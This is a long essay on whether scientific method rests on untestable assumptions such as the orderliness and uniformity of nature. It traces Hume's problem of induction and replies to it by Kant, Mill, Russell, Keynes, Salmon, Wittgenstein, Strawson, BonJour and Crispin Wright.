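# Whether scientific method rests on untestable axioms, and what that means for science as a self-correcting process

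## What science is said to assume, and Hume's argument that it cannot be proved

The scientific method is the practice of answering questions about the natural world by observation, experiment and reasoning from the results. Many scientists and philosophers hold that it assumes that nature is orderly, that this order extends to times and places nobody has observed, and that human beings can discover it. People have long disputed whether science can check these assumptions. If it cannot, the usual description of science as self-correcting would need a qualification, since science could not correct a few of its own beliefs. Much of the dispute goes back to an argument that the Scottish philosopher David Hume published in 1739 and again, in a shorter form, in 1748.

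### The usual lists

Horrobin gave the shortest list in *The Assumptions of Science* (1969), where he wrote that every scientist must assume that the universe is orderly and that the human brain can unravel the order. He thought neither assumption could be proved, even in theory, and added that no scientist he knew ever thought about them. Gauch, a crop scientist at Cornell University who has also written textbooks on scientific method, found similar assumptions in position papers of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the world's largest scientific organisation. In *Science, Worldviews, and Education* (2009), he described these as the assumptions that the world is orderly and that people can comprehend it. He added a third, that the physical world exists.

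Longer lists mostly spell out these assumptions in more detail. Under the National Research Council's *Next Generation Science Standards* (2013), written for American schools, the youngest pupils learn that science assumes natural events happen today as they happened in the past. By high school, the assumption extends to the future and to the whole universe, described as a single system with consistent basic laws. An undated course page from Case Western Reserve University, *The Nature of Scientific Knowledge*, lists laws that do not change arbitrarily from place to place or over time, and ends with the line "God doesn't cheat". The fullest list, in the philosopher Van Woudenberg's *Presuppositions of (human movement) science* (2017), includes order, truths that hold whether or not anybody believes them, a human capacity for knowledge, and mostly reliable perception, memory and reasoning.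 It also includes norms, such as that researchers should seek significant results over trivial ones.

Apart from the norms, the lists reduce to five assumptions: that there is an external world, that it is orderly, that its order is uniform across space and time, that this order can be known, and that our senses and reasoning are good enough to know it. Some of these could be true while others are false. A world could have order without uniformity if it were orderly until midnight tonight and chaotic afterwards. Or it could be orderly throughout, but in a way too intricate for any human brain to understand.

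Horrobin remarks that scientists never think about these assumptions, which makes it less clear in what sense science "assumes" them. A presupposition here is something an inference or inquiry needs to be true but does not itself establish. Under van Woudenberg's test, an activity presupposes a statement if nobody can sensibly engage in the activity while denying the statement. Tennis players need never have considered whether rackets can hit balls, but it would be odd to play while denying it. By the same test, research presupposes order.

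But van Woudenberg's test only rules out denying that nature is orderly, so a scientist could still have no opinion on the matter. Similarly, a prospector cannot sensibly dig while insisting that there is no gold, but he can dig without believing that there is any. A reader called Yair made nearly this objection in a comment on *Scientific Method in Practice (Pt. 6)* (2011), a post about one of Gauch's textbooks on the blog Words, Ideas, and Things. He wrote that science hopes for order and tentatively supposes particular versions of it as hypotheses. A blog comment carries no authority, but the objection is fair.

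### Untested, untestable, unjustified

Discussions of these assumptions often confuse three different claims. An assumption is untested if nobody has checked it, untestable if nobody could, and unjustified if there is no good reason to accept it. An untestable assumption is also untested, but that is the only case in which one of these claims implies another.

A clinic that trusts a new blood-pressure monitor without checking it is making an untested assumption, but one it can test by comparing the monitor with another instrument. Van Woudenberg contrasts cases like this with what he regards as the real presuppositions of science. Researchers can measure the consistency of repeated results on the Wingate test, a measure of anaerobic power (he cites a figure of 0.91, where 1.00 would be perfect), and they can do so by means that do not involve the Wingate test. Nobody can do the same for perception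 as a whole, because every check on what people see relies in the end on somebody seeing, hearing or touching something. He concludes that science cannot establish that our faculties are reliable.

Horrobin's word was "unproveable", which is weaker than "untestable". A claim that cannot be proved can still be tested if evidence could count against it. No number of samples proves that all copper conducts electricity, but one sample that did not conduct would be evidence against it. Perception can also provide evidence against itself, at least in particular cases, as when a stick half under water looks bent but feels straight.

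An assumption can also be untestable without being unjustified. From "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet", one may infer "the street is wet". It is hard to imagine an observation that would count against this rule of inference, but few people would call it unjustified for that reason. Gauch (2012) takes a similar view of the assumptions of science in *Science's presuppositions*. He holds that they cannot be proved, because they have to be in place before anything can serve as evidence, but that this does not make them arbitrary. In another chapter of the same book, *Scientific Method in Brief* (2012), he argues that giving reasons must stop somewhere.

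Gauch also invokes the logical principle that an argument cannot conclude what it presupposes without being circular. This is true within a single argument, but one laboratory may investigate what another presupposes. An optician, for example, can study the telescope optics that an astronomer takes for granted. The principle therefore gives no reason to think that a presupposition must always remain one. If order and uniformity are special, it must be because they are so general that no inquiry could investigate them without using them.

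### Why no hypothesis faces a test alone

An assumption is testable if some possible observation would count against it, given the other assumptions in use. The other assumptions matter because, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), a hypothesis in physics yields a prediction only when combined with assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of the theory, so a failed prediction counts against the whole group. If a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ together imply an observation O, and O does not occur, then at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone.

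Gauch uses a simple example to show that a conclusion always needs presuppositions as well as evidence. A friend flips a coin out of your sight, puts it in a lidded cup if it lands heads, and puts it somewhere else if it lands tails. You lift the lid and see a coin. To conclude that there is a coin in the cup, you need the observation, a rule of logic, and the premise that, in ordinary circumstances, seeing a thing implies that it is there. The example also illustrates Duhem's point if the friend announces heads but the cup looks empty. She may have misread the coin or dropped it, she may be teasing you, or the cup may have a false bottom. The empty cup counts against her announcement only if you have already set the other possibilities aside.

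Anyone who wants to defend the assumption that nature is orderly has the same latitude. When something behaves irregularly, a scientist can suppose that it has a hidden, perfectly regular cause and look for it. The search often succeeds. When it fails, she can keep searching, and she is never logically required to conclude that this part of nature has no order. The views differ partly on whether this makes the assumption untestable or only very hard to give up.

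### Hume's argument

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to a general law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes a pattern in which someone has seen many As, all of them B, and infers that all As are B. Induction is useful because its conclusion goes beyond its premises, but for the same reason the conclusion can be false when the premises are true, which cannot happen in a valid deduction.

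Hume used the example of bread, which has nourished us in the past, so we expect a similar-looking loaf to nourish us tomorrow. He pointed out that we know of no connection between the qualities we can perceive in a loaf, such as its colour and texture, and its hidden power to nourish. We know from experience only that the loaves we ate nourished us when we ate them, and Hume asked why we should extend this to other loaves and other times. He had written in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that if reason makes the extension, it must rely on the principle that unobserved instances resemble observed ones and that the course of nature stays the same (the uniformity principle).

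The argument that no reasoning supports the principle has gone through many versions. The reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* has eight premises, which run, lightly reworded, as follows:

- P1. There are two kinds of argument: demonstrative ones, which use reason alone, and probable ones, which draw on experience.
- P2. The inference about the next loaf presupposes the uniformity principle.
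- P3. A demonstrative argument establishes only what it would be a contradiction to deny.
- P4. It is no contradiction to deny the uniformity principle.
- P5. Any probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that principle.
- P6. An argument for a principle may not presuppose the same principle.
- P7. If there is no argument for the uniformity principle, no chain of reasoning leads from the premises to the conclusion of an inference that presupposes it.
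- P8. If no such chain of reasoning exists, the inference is not justified.

P3 and P4 rule out proving the uniformity principle by reason alone. Hume begins *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the section of his 1748 book that contains the later version of the argument, by setting apart truths that thought can discover without consulting anything in the world, such as that three times five equals half of thirty. The uniformity principle is not one of these truths. I can imagine, without contradicting myself, a loaf that looks, smells and feels like all the others but poisons me, so logic and arithmetic don't rule it out.

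P5 and P6 rule out using experience to support the principle, even the experience of its past success. Every day so far, I have expected the new loaf to resemble the earlier ones, and it has. But this record consists entirely of loaves I have already eaten. To apply it to tomorrow's loaf, I must assume that tomorrow will resemble the days on which the principle held, which is the principle I set out to support.

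Chemistry does not help either. We now know that bread nourishes because it contains starch, which the body breaks down into sugar. Hume did not know this, but he answered this kind of appeal in a passage that van Woudenberg quotes. He argues that we learned about the nature of bodies from past experience, and that this hidden nature may change without any change in how the bodies look. The chemist's knowledge of starch rests on samples already analysed, so it does not prove that other starch will behave the same way.

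P1 to P6 imply that there is no argument for the uniformity principle. P7 applies this result to the loaf and, with P8, it follows that my expectation of breakfast is not justified.

Two details affect how strong the argument is. The first is that "demonstrative" and "probable" cannot simply mean "deductive" and "inductive". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a deduction from premises about the world can have a conclusion that can be denied without contradiction, which would make P3 false. The argument is therefore worded in terms of reason alone and experience. The second detail concerns P2. Hume first stated the uniformity principle as the claim that the course of nature always continues the same, which is far more than the inference about the loaf requires. Taken without limits, the principle is false, since some things change and some regularities break down. Van Woudenberg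 claims that if the world were not orderly, the prediction that water will freeze at 0 degrees Celsius next year would be false. That does not follow, because the prediction requires water to behave next year as it has before, and water might do so even if much else became disorderly. The philosopher Nelson Goodman later raised a related difficulty with his invented colour word "grue", which shows that "resembles" means little until someone says in what respect.

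Still, narrowing the principle does not answer the argument. One can drop the principle and ask what supports the inference that the next loaf will nourish because past loaves did. Denying that it will nourish is no contradiction, so reason alone does not support the inference. An appeal to experience still threatens to be circular, though without the principle it is less obvious exactly how.

### What Hume meant by it

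In the *Treatise*, Hume asked how the mind works, and specifically whether experience leads us from cause to effect by means of the understanding or by an association of perceptions. His answer was custom. After seeing flame and heat together often enough, we expect heat when we see flame, and he thought we can no more help this than we can help feeling love when someone is kind to us. Readers have mostly taken him for a sceptic who thought induction unjustified, though he might not have recognised himself in that description. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1946 that if the problem of induction had no solution, there would be no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity.

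The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that two modern interpreters, Don Garrett and David Owen, read the argument as cognitive psychology because of such passages. On their reading, it ends with the finding that no chain of reasoning produces our expectations, and Hume never asserted P8. Others hold that he was attacking only the rationalists of his day, who believed that some inductive arguments were demonstrative. That is harder to believe, because half of the argument deals with reasoning from experience, which he would have had no reason to discuss if they were his only target.

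Hume's practice supports Garrett and Owen to some extent. The *Treatise* includes rules for judging causes and effects, among them that the same cause always produces the same effect, and it allows that one careful experiment can be enough to discover a cause. Both would be odd in a book whose author thought all such inferences equally worthless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, arguing that almost nobody before the twentieth century took Hume to have a problem with induction. It traces the familiar form of the problem to a group of Cambridge philosophers that included C. D. Broad, who spoke in 1926 of a skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic.

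If P1 to P8 are true, induction is unjustified, whoever first put them together. But the dispute over the argument's history shows that it is most open to challenge at P8. P1 to P7 concern which arguments exist. P8 is the only premise that requires a belief to have a supporting argument in order to be justified, and Hume may not have held it.

### Where the replies part company with the argument

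Each of the main replies can be placed by the premise it rejects, or by what it does with the conclusion.

- A reply that descends from Immanuel Kant rejects P3, and holds that reason alone can establish some truths about the world even though denying them is no contradiction.
- Some defenders of induction by probability concede that reason alone cannot make the next loaf certain to nourish, but argue that it can show the loaf is very likely to.
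- Those who trace each inference to particular facts about its own subject, such as facts about bread, reject P2, since on their view no general principle of uniformity comes into it.
- Those who think that induction can support itself reject P6 for rule-circular arguments, which use a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable.
- Those who think that our most basic assumptions need no proof reject P8.
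- Those who call induction the best bet also reject P8, and offer a weaker justification, namely that induction will do well if any method does.
- Karl Popper accepted the sceptical conclusion and denied that it harms science, because, as Okasha (2016), in *Philosophy of Science*, reports, he claimed that scientists need only deductive inferences.
- The remaining reply accepts that there is no argument for the uniformity principle and adopts it openly as a postulate, a presupposition stated and accepted without proof.

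## The view that science rests on postulates it cannot test

The case for postulates starts from the nearly universal belief that science has given us some knowledge of things nobody has observed, such as tomorrow's tides or the inside of the sun. Observations alone imply nothing about such things, so we need some general principle to connect them to what we have observed. Hume argued that neither experience nor logic can supply this principle. If he is right, anyone who thinks that science gives us such knowledge must also think that some of our knowledge of the world does not come from experience. Bertrand Russell, who developed this view most fully, wrote that either "we know something independently of experience, or science is moonshine" (quoted in the philosopher Christopher Pincock's *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism*).

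The argument leaves open which principle we know, and how. Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill had each offered an answer before Russell.

### Kant and Mill

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant agreed with Hume that we could not learn from experience that every event has a cause, but argued that without this idea we could not experience events at all. When I look over a house, I can see the roof before the door or the door before the roof. When I watch a boat drift downstream, I see it upstream first and then further down, and I cannot reverse the order. My perceptions come one after another in both cases, so I cannot tell from their succession alone that the boat has moved and the house has not changed. Kant held that I can tell the difference only by supposing that some rule, and hence some cause, fixes the order of the boat's positions.

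Even if Kant is right that nobody will ever experience an uncaused event, it doesn't follow that bread will nourish us tomorrow, to use Hume's example. Nourishment may always have a cause without bread being the cause tomorrow, and Kant himself thought that we have to learn particular laws from experience. His argument also doesn't show that experience will continue. If all order ended at midnight, nobody would experience an exception to Kant's principle, because nobody would experience anything.

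Mill tried to derive the principle from experience. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he called the uniformity of nature the fundamental axiom of induction, but held that it was itself a very broad induction. People first learn that fire burns and that water drowns, and only much later notice such regularities wherever they look. The general law can then support weaker generalisations. A chemist trusts one careful measurement of a new compound's melting point because so many other substances have been found to have fixed melting points.

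The obvious objection is that Mill uses induction to establish the axiom that induction needs. He thought that counting instances becomes less risky as the generalisation becomes wider, because a law that covers everything has had the most opportunities to fail. Even if he was right, he was still using the observed part of nature as a guide to the rest. Mill also limited his trust in the axiom, writing that it would be folly to affirm confidently that the law of causation holds in distant parts of the stellar regions. Astronomers now assume much more than Mill did whenever they infer a remote galaxy's composition from its light.

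### Why counting instances is not enough

Russell at first hoped for a single principle of induction. Pincock (2020), in *Russell and Logical Empiricism*, quotes a 1914 version, according to which a proposition that is true in all of a very large number of known instances will very probably be true in any further instance. Thirty years later, Russell still thought he could offer only "a dogmatic assertion" that we know this principle or one that serves the same purpose. Otherwise, he thought, we would have to give up nearly everything that science and common sense count as knowledge. But at about the same time, he discovered that his principle was false.

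Suppose someone has seen a thousand swans, all white. By the 1914 principle, the next swan will very probably be white. But the thousand swans also belong to the class of all white things except the next swan, so by the same principle the next swan will very probably belong to that class, even though the definition excludes it.

Russell put the point more generally in a manuscript from about 1945. He claimed that most of the classes that contain the n things observed so far will not contain the next one. If every class counts equally, the correct figure is one half, because among N things, 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ classes contain the n observed ones, and half of these contain any given further thing. This is still a serious problem for the principle, since however many white swans we had seen, counting alone would give only an even chance that a class containing all of them also contained the next one.

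Counting instances does not explain why nobody reasons about the class of white things minus one swan. Only some classes are fit for induction, and Russell concluded that the difference must depend on what the world is like. Goodman raised essentially the same problem with "grue". Pincock thinks that the two men discovered it independently, and both dated their discovery to 1944.

### Keynes's condition

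The economist John Maynard Keynes had already reached a similar conclusion through probability. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he asked when the probability of "all As are B" approaches certainty as more As turn out to be B. He found two conditions. First, if the generalisation is false, the probability of an unbroken run of favourable cases must approach zero as the run gets longer. Second, the generalisation must have a non-zero prior, meaning a probability above zero before the evidence at hand is counted. Alemañ Berenguer's *On the gnoseologic principles of Bertrand Russell* quotes Russell explaining that the second condition is the more important.

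The reason is easy to see from the formula for the probability of the generalisation after n favourable cases:

p / (p + (1 − p)qₙ)

Here p is the prior and qₙ is the probability that n As would all be B if the generalisation were false. Suppose that p is 1 per cent and that, if the generalisation is false, each further A has a 90 per cent chance of being B. After 50 favourable cases the probability of the generalisation is about 66 per cent, and after 100 it is about 99.7 per cent. But if p is zero, the probability stays at zero however many favourable cases there are.

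It is hard to say where a non-zero prior could come from. A thousand white swans fit "all swans are white", but they also fit "all swans are white until Thursday" and endlessly many other generalisations, which cannot all have a substantial prior. Keynes suggested that nature has limited variety, meaning that any object has only a finite number of independent qualities and its other properties come in groups with these. When two properties keep turning up together, there is then some chance that they belong to the same group.

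The French philosopher Jean Nicod objected that this was too weak. As Pincock explains, Nicod wanted there to be some probability that an object has fewer independent qualities than a definite number. Russell agreed, and had also pointed out in his review of Keynes's book that a limit on nature's variety is not a truth of logic. If nature has such a limit, that is a fact about the world, and induction cannot establish it without assuming it.

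### Russell's five postulates

In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Russell tried to work out exactly which facts about the world induction relies on. He took inferences that everybody accepts, asked what the world would have to be like for them to be mostly sound, and ended with five postulates. He thought that the list could probably be shorter, though he had not managed to shorten it himself. The postulates are as follows:

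- Quasi-permanence: given any event, there is very often a very similar event nearby at a neighbouring time. If you look away from a mug of tea and back again, you expect to see much the same mug in much the same place. Russell meant this to replace the old idea of substance. On his account, the mug is a series of similar events, and there need be nothing underneath them that lasts.
- Separable causal lines: one can often pick out a series of events in which one or two members are enough to infer something about all the others. A cricketer who sees a ball leave the bat can run to where it will land, without knowing about the rest of the universe.
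- Continuity in causal lines: when one event causes another some distance away, a continuous chain of events connects them. If a train goes into a tunnel and comes out a minute later, we suppose that it was in the tunnel in between.
- The structural postulate: when many events with the same complex structure occur around a centre, they can usually be traced back to an event with that structure at the centre. If thousands of households hear the same speech on the radio, the reason is that one prime minister gave it.
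- Analogy: if there is reason to believe that A causes B wherever we can observe both, then B probably occurs in cases where we observe A but cannot check for B, and the other way round. You feel pain when you burn your hand and snatch it away, so when a friend does the same, you infer that she is in pain. Russell (1959) thought that the postulate's most important function was to justify this belief in other minds.

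Words like "often" and "usually" matter here, because Russell wanted only to give some generalisations a non-zero prior and deny it to others. He even held that the postulates need not be true for this purpose, so long as they have some probability. But we then have to ask where that probability comes from.

Alemañ Berenguer considers the postulate of analogy the most dispensable because he thinks it more or less restates the belief in induction. This is partly fair, since the postulate extends a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones. But it applies only where there is already reason to believe that A causes B, so it cannot be the whole of induction. He is less critical of the other postulates. In chaotic systems, for example, tiny initial differences lead to large ones later, but physicists can still study such a system apart from the rest of the universe, as the postulate of separable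 causal lines requires.

This defence is a little surprising because it treats discoveries in physics as relevant to postulates that are supposed to be untestable. Russell argued that experience cannot establish the postulates, but even if that is right, experience might still count against them. He wrote that inferences made in accordance with them "are not found to contradict experience", which suggests that such a contradiction was possible.

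### How anyone could know them

Russell did not think that anyone could prove the postulates. In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), he described a gradual development from what he called "animal expectation" to the laws of quantum physics. An animal that smells food expects it to be good, and such expectations are often correct because animals are adapted to their surroundings. People have the same kind of habits, but they can also reflect on them and refine them, and by doing so they arrive at the postulates.

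Whether this amounts to knowledge depends on what the world is like. Pincock reads Russell as an early externalist, someone who thinks facts a person is unaware of can help to justify her beliefs. In his illustration, two people have exactly the same thoughts and reason equally well to the same postulates, but only one lives in a world that fits them. On this view, only that person knows the postulates, though neither can tell which of the two she is. Russell therefore rejects P8 of Hume's argument, the premise that a belief needs a supporting argument to be justified.

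Graham Stevens thinks there is too little evidence for reading Russell this way, and Russell does write earlier in *Human Knowledge* that the reasons for any belief must lie in data. Pincock replies that the passage about animals comes near the end of the book, and that Russell asked in the preface for later statements to override earlier ones.

Grayling (2003), in *Russell, Experience, and the Roots of Science*, objects that the argument shows at most that the postulates have worked so far, which looks like the unsupported induction that Russell warned against. Pincock answers that past success only reassures us, and that the fit between our expectations and the world justifies the postulates. This meets the objection, but it only lets Russell say that we know the postulates if the world fits them. He cannot give someone who doubts that the world fits them a reason to believe it.

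### Burks, Salmon and the charge of faith

The American philosopher Arthur Burks argued in papers of 1953 and 1955 that there is no single set of postulates behind induction, because different inductive methods have different postulates. Suppose, for example, that three people have drawn ten red balls in a row from a bag whose contents they do not know. One takes the run as a sign that the next ball will be red, another thinks it tells her nothing, and the third thinks red is now less likely. Each view can be internally consistent. If the third person's predictions keep failing, she can take this as a sign that they are about to succeed. Russell could reply that his postulates belong to the method people actually use, but that would not show that they ought to use it.

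Wesley Salmon, another American philosopher of science, thought the whole approach failed. He wrote in 1966 that admitting postulates that nobody has justified, or could justify, amounts to making scientific method "a matter of faith". If scientists may assume whatever they need, it is hard to see why others may not do the same. Russell himself had made a similar complaint in a 1919 book on the philosophy of mathematics, where he remarked that postulating what we want has the same advantages as theft over honest toil.

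Russell's best reply to Salmon is that any other starting point is worse. Russell thought that we would make no progress if we began by doubting everything, so we should accept what ordinarily passes for knowledge unless we have a particular reason to reject it. He still found doubt useful for seeing which beliefs depend on which others, just as a mathematician might ask how much of geometry survives without the axiom of parallels, without having to believe that the axiom is false. Wittgenstein, who called certainties of this kind hinges, went further and questioned whether they need justification at all.

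Grayling points out that Russell assumed science was discovering the truth about the world, and mainly wanted to explain how creatures with our limited experience could come to know it. Salmon was therefore asking for something Russell had not set out to provide. Russell's postulates were also not arbitrary, because he drew them from inferences that even his critics make every day. Still, if "faith" just means belief without proof, Salmon was right to use the word.

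### Whether science and religion are on a par

Some religious writers have used the conclusion to argue for God. C. S. Lewis, in *Miracles* (1947), used Hume's argument to show that experience cannot make the uniformity of nature even probable. He concluded that we can trust our sense that nature is orderly only if both nature and our minds come from a rational creator. The Calvinist philosopher Greg Bahnsen made a similar argument in a 1985 debate with the atheist Gordon Stein, challenging him to account for the uniformity of nature without God.

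The physicist Paul Davies argued in *Taking Science on Faith*, a 2007 *New York Times* article, that science rests on faith, as religion does. His reasons were that all science assumes nature is ordered in a rational and intelligible way, and that physicists accept nature's laws without being able to say where they come from. He wanted physicists to explain the laws from within the universe so that science would no longer need this faith, and he did not mean the comparison as a recommendation of religion.

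Davies's complaint that the laws have no explanation is weaker than it looks, because we can have good evidence for something we cannot explain. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieves pain long before 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed how it works. The assumption of order is harder to defend because, as Russell conceded, nobody can prove it.

But even if science and religion both start from something unproved, it does not follow that they are equally well founded. By the same reasoning, astrology would be as well founded as either, and so would every religion that contradicts Lewis's. Two unproved beliefs can still differ in how much they claim and in whether anyone can do without them.

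Religious people rely on Russell's postulates as much as scientists do. Someone who opens a scripture relies on quasi-permanence in assuming that the words are the same as they were yesterday, and a scholar who infers a lost original from several similar manuscripts uses the structural postulate. Belief in God therefore adds to the postulates of science rather than replacing them, and it needs some support of its own. Many people also live without that belief, while it is hard to imagine anyone living without assuming quasi-permanence.

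Lewis and Bahnsen would object that belief in God supports the other assumptions. If a creator keeps nature orderly, that would explain why bread goes on nourishing us. But a creator could also decide to end the order tomorrow, so the explanation helps only if we assume that this creator will not. A believer might point out that God has been constant so far, but inferring that God will stay constant is another induction. Or she might say that constancy is part of God's nature, which is a further claim about the unobserved future. She can adopt that claim as a postulate, but then she is in no better position than Russell.

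Davies's comparison succeeds against people who reject religion only because it starts from something unproved, since by that standard they should reject science too. But most atheists have other objections, such as the lack of good evidence for particular miracles.

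## The view that such assumptions need no proof

Salmon complains that unproved postulates turn scientific method into a matter of faith, but he assumes that they ought to have a proof. Some philosophers reply that it is a mistake to ask for one. They think that people can give reasons only if they take some things for granted, including the uniformity of nature or something close to it. If they are right, scientists are not at fault for being unable to prove this assumption.

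### Doubt and its hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed this in notes from the last year and a half of his life, which his executors published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He was thinking partly of the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who claimed to know for certain that he had two hands, among other things. In one note, Wittgenstein asks whether he can doubt that he has a brain. He has no grounds for doubting it, even though nobody has ever seen it and one can imagine a surgeon opening his skull and finding it empty. Wittgenstein thought doubts need grounds just as beliefs do.

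Anyone who has grounds for a doubt relies on something else that she does not doubt. A historian may check a story about Napoleon against letters and army records, but Wittgenstein noted that we do not check whether all the reports about Napoleon rest on forgery or delusion. To check that, the historian would need other documents that she trusted. A chemist may doubt the result of an experiment without doubting that the flask is there, or that the figures in her notebook stay the same while she adds them up. Wittgenstein compared such certainties to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." He rejected the explanation that we do not question them only because we cannot investigate everything.

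The argument shows that every inquiry leaves something unexamined, but it doesn't follow that they all leave the same thing unexamined. In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014), the British philosopher Crispin Wright gives a further reason for treating the uniformity of nature as a hinge. Someone who doubts that nature is fairly uniform cannot rationally generalise from any sample.

Wittgenstein found that sort of doubt hard to understand. In a passage from *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he imagines someone who says that information about the past could never convince him about the future. Wittgenstein asks what else this person expects to be told, and what else he would count as grounds for believing something about the future.

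### Strawson on what "reasonable" means

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson built an argument on this question in *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952). Suppose someone believes that all swans are white. If we ask for her grounds, she may reply that she has seen a great many swans in many different places, and all were white. We would normally accept this as a good answer, even though her belief may turn out to be false, but we would not if she had seen only three swans in one park. We therefore have standards for judging particular inductive inferences, and some inferences meet them.

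Strawson thought there was nothing further to ask about induction as a whole. The law of the land determines whether a parking fine is legal, but it makes no sense to ask whether the whole legal system is legal, because there is no further law to judge it by. Similarly, Strawson held that it is true by definition that a belief is reasonable when it fits the evidence, and that the evidence for a generalisation is strong when the favourable instances are many and varied. On his view, asking whether induction is reasonable is like asking whether it is reasonable to fit our beliefs to the evidence, which is what being reasonable means.

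He also thought that people who want more are often asking for induction to be a kind of deduction. Isaiah Berlin had made a similar charge in 1937, in *Induction and Hypothesis*. Berlin thought that our use of the word "knowledge" both for what we deduce and for what we learn from experience had misled rationalist philosophers into demanding a logical guarantee for each step in both.

The legal comparison also suggests what is wrong with the argument. Even if induction is reasonable by definition, we can ask whether it leads to true beliefs, much as we can ask whether a legal system is just even if we cannot ask whether it is legal. The American philosopher Laurence BonJour objected in 1998 that a belief may meet all our usual inductive standards without our having any reason to think it likely to be true. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), he had already required every theory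 of justification to supply some argument that people who follow its standards are likely to arrive at the truth, a requirement quoted in Hauptli's *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8* (2013).

Strawson anticipated part of this, allowing that whether induction will go on succeeding is a separate question that depends on contingent facts. Hutcheson, in *Vindicating Strawson*, argues that critics such as Salmon attacked Strawson unjustly, partly because they did not identify precisely which problem was at issue. If Strawson claimed only that induction counts as reasonable, BonJour's objection does not refute him.

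But this defence gives up most of what made the argument interesting. Hume asked whether the next loaf will nourish us, and learning that "reasonable" is the right word for expecting it to doesn't answer him. Suppose the people of some village use their word for "reasonable" only for predictions that come from tarot cards. They could say, as Strawson did of induction, that trusting the cards is reasonable by definition, but we would still want to know whether the cards were right.

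But BonJour's own standard is hard to meet. He tried to meet it by arguing from reason alone that if a steady proportion of observed As have been Bs, in suitably varied circumstances, then the usual inductive conclusion is likely to be true. *Bonjour's A Priori Justification of Induction* calls this a valiant attempt to revive a kind of argument that had gone out of fashion. If the argument fails, BonJour has to accept either Hume's conclusion or a weaker standard.

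### Wright's entitlement

Wright proposed a weaker standard in *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004), a symposium with Martin Davies. He pointed out that Hume's reasoning shows at most that nobody can get evidence for the uniformity of nature without already relying on it. To conclude that we have no warrant for accepting it, the sceptic must also assume that a warrant always consists of evidence. Wright rejected that assumption and used "entitlement" to mean a warrant to accept something without any evidence, whether from observation or pure reasoning, that it is true.

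He compares entitlements to rights, which people can have without knowing it. A small child is entitled to believe what she sees, even if she has never wondered whether her eyes work.

One kind of entitlement belongs to what he calls cognitive projects, which consist of a question and a way of answering it. If I want to know how many books are on my shelf, I can count them and arrive at 26. The project presupposes that I am seeing and remembering properly, and that books are not appearing and vanishing while I count. By Wright's definition, these are presuppositions because doubting them in advance would commit me to doubting that the count was worth anything. I am entitled to such a presupposition under two conditions:

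- I have no sufficient reason to think it false.
- Any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that were no more secure to begin with, and so on without end.

I could have my eyes tested, for example, but I would then have to trust them when I read the optician's report.

The conditions are meant to exclude prejudices as well as to allow the assumptions we need. Wright imagines someone who tries to pick winners at Newmarket by rolling a pair of dice for each horse. This project presupposes that the dice are a good guide. He is not entitled to that assumption, because we have every reason to doubt it and because he could test the dice against the race results, relying only on assumptions that are much more secure.

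For uniformity itself, Wright argues from what anyone needs in order to act. To decide whether to drive or walk to the station, we have to know what would happen if we did each. Claims about what would happen are true only if nature has regularities. We cannot stop making decisions, and we have no reason to think that nature lacks the regularities we need, so we are entitled to trust that it has them. If a regularity affects what we can observe, there will be inductive evidence for it, and we know of no more reliable sign. Wright concludes that it is rational to use induction.

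This supports weaker assumptions than scientists usually make. A driver has to assume that her brakes will keep working and the road will stay where it is, but she doesn't have to assume anything about the laws of nature in a distant galaxy. Wright claims only that nature has enough discoverable regularities to make looking for them worthwhile. An astronomer who assumes that the same laws hold throughout the universe needs further support.

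Wright also thinks that we must do more than act as though nature were uniform. If you measure a table with the only tape you have, and you don't know whether the tape is accurate, you can use the result provisionally, but you cannot rationally be confident in it while remaining open-minded about the tape. Wright therefore describes the right attitude to uniformity as trust, which excludes doubt but does not depend on evidence.

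Wright argues that beliefs about the world can rest on trust without being mere trust themselves. We may have good evidence for a particular belief, such as that there is a hand in front of us, even though we have only an entitlement to the assumption that makes the evidence good. But we lose the ability to know that we know. He admits that this only limits the damage, and that it will disappoint anyone who hoped to find a mistake in the sceptic's reasoning.

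Entitlement also differs from knowledge of Russell's postulates. On Pincock's reading, people know the postulates only if the world fits them. On Wright's view, people could be entitled to trust the postulates even if the world did not fit them, because entitlement does not generally depend on what the world is like.

### Permission and truth

This last feature leaves Wright open to BonJour's objection. Someone can be entitled to trust nature to stay orderly even in a world where all order will end at midnight. Duncan Pritchard complained in 2007 that Wright had given only a practical reason to proceed as if certain things were true. In *Entitlement and rationality* (2007), Jenkins examined several arguments that entitlement makes it rational to accept something in the sense that matters for knowledge, and concluded that none succeeds.

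Wright replied in 2014 that practical reasons are reasons that depend on a person's goals. Pascal argued that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, which is not evidence that God exists. But if our goal is truth or understanding, a reason that serves this goal is as relevant to knowledge as evidence is.

Wright saw that this was not enough. Suppose that a demon offers to teach you powerful new methods of mathematical proof if you first believe Goldbach's unproved conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Believing it would help you discover many truths, but something would still be wrong with believing it. He therefore added that a real entitlement must not compromise our intellectual standards.

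Wright then had to explain why trusting in uniformity doesn't compromise them too. He answered that nobody who inquires can follow the rule that one should accept nothing without evidence, because an observation counts as evidence for one thing rather than another only if we already accept something else. He thought no sensible ideal of inquiry could include a rule that we could obey only by giving up inquiry.

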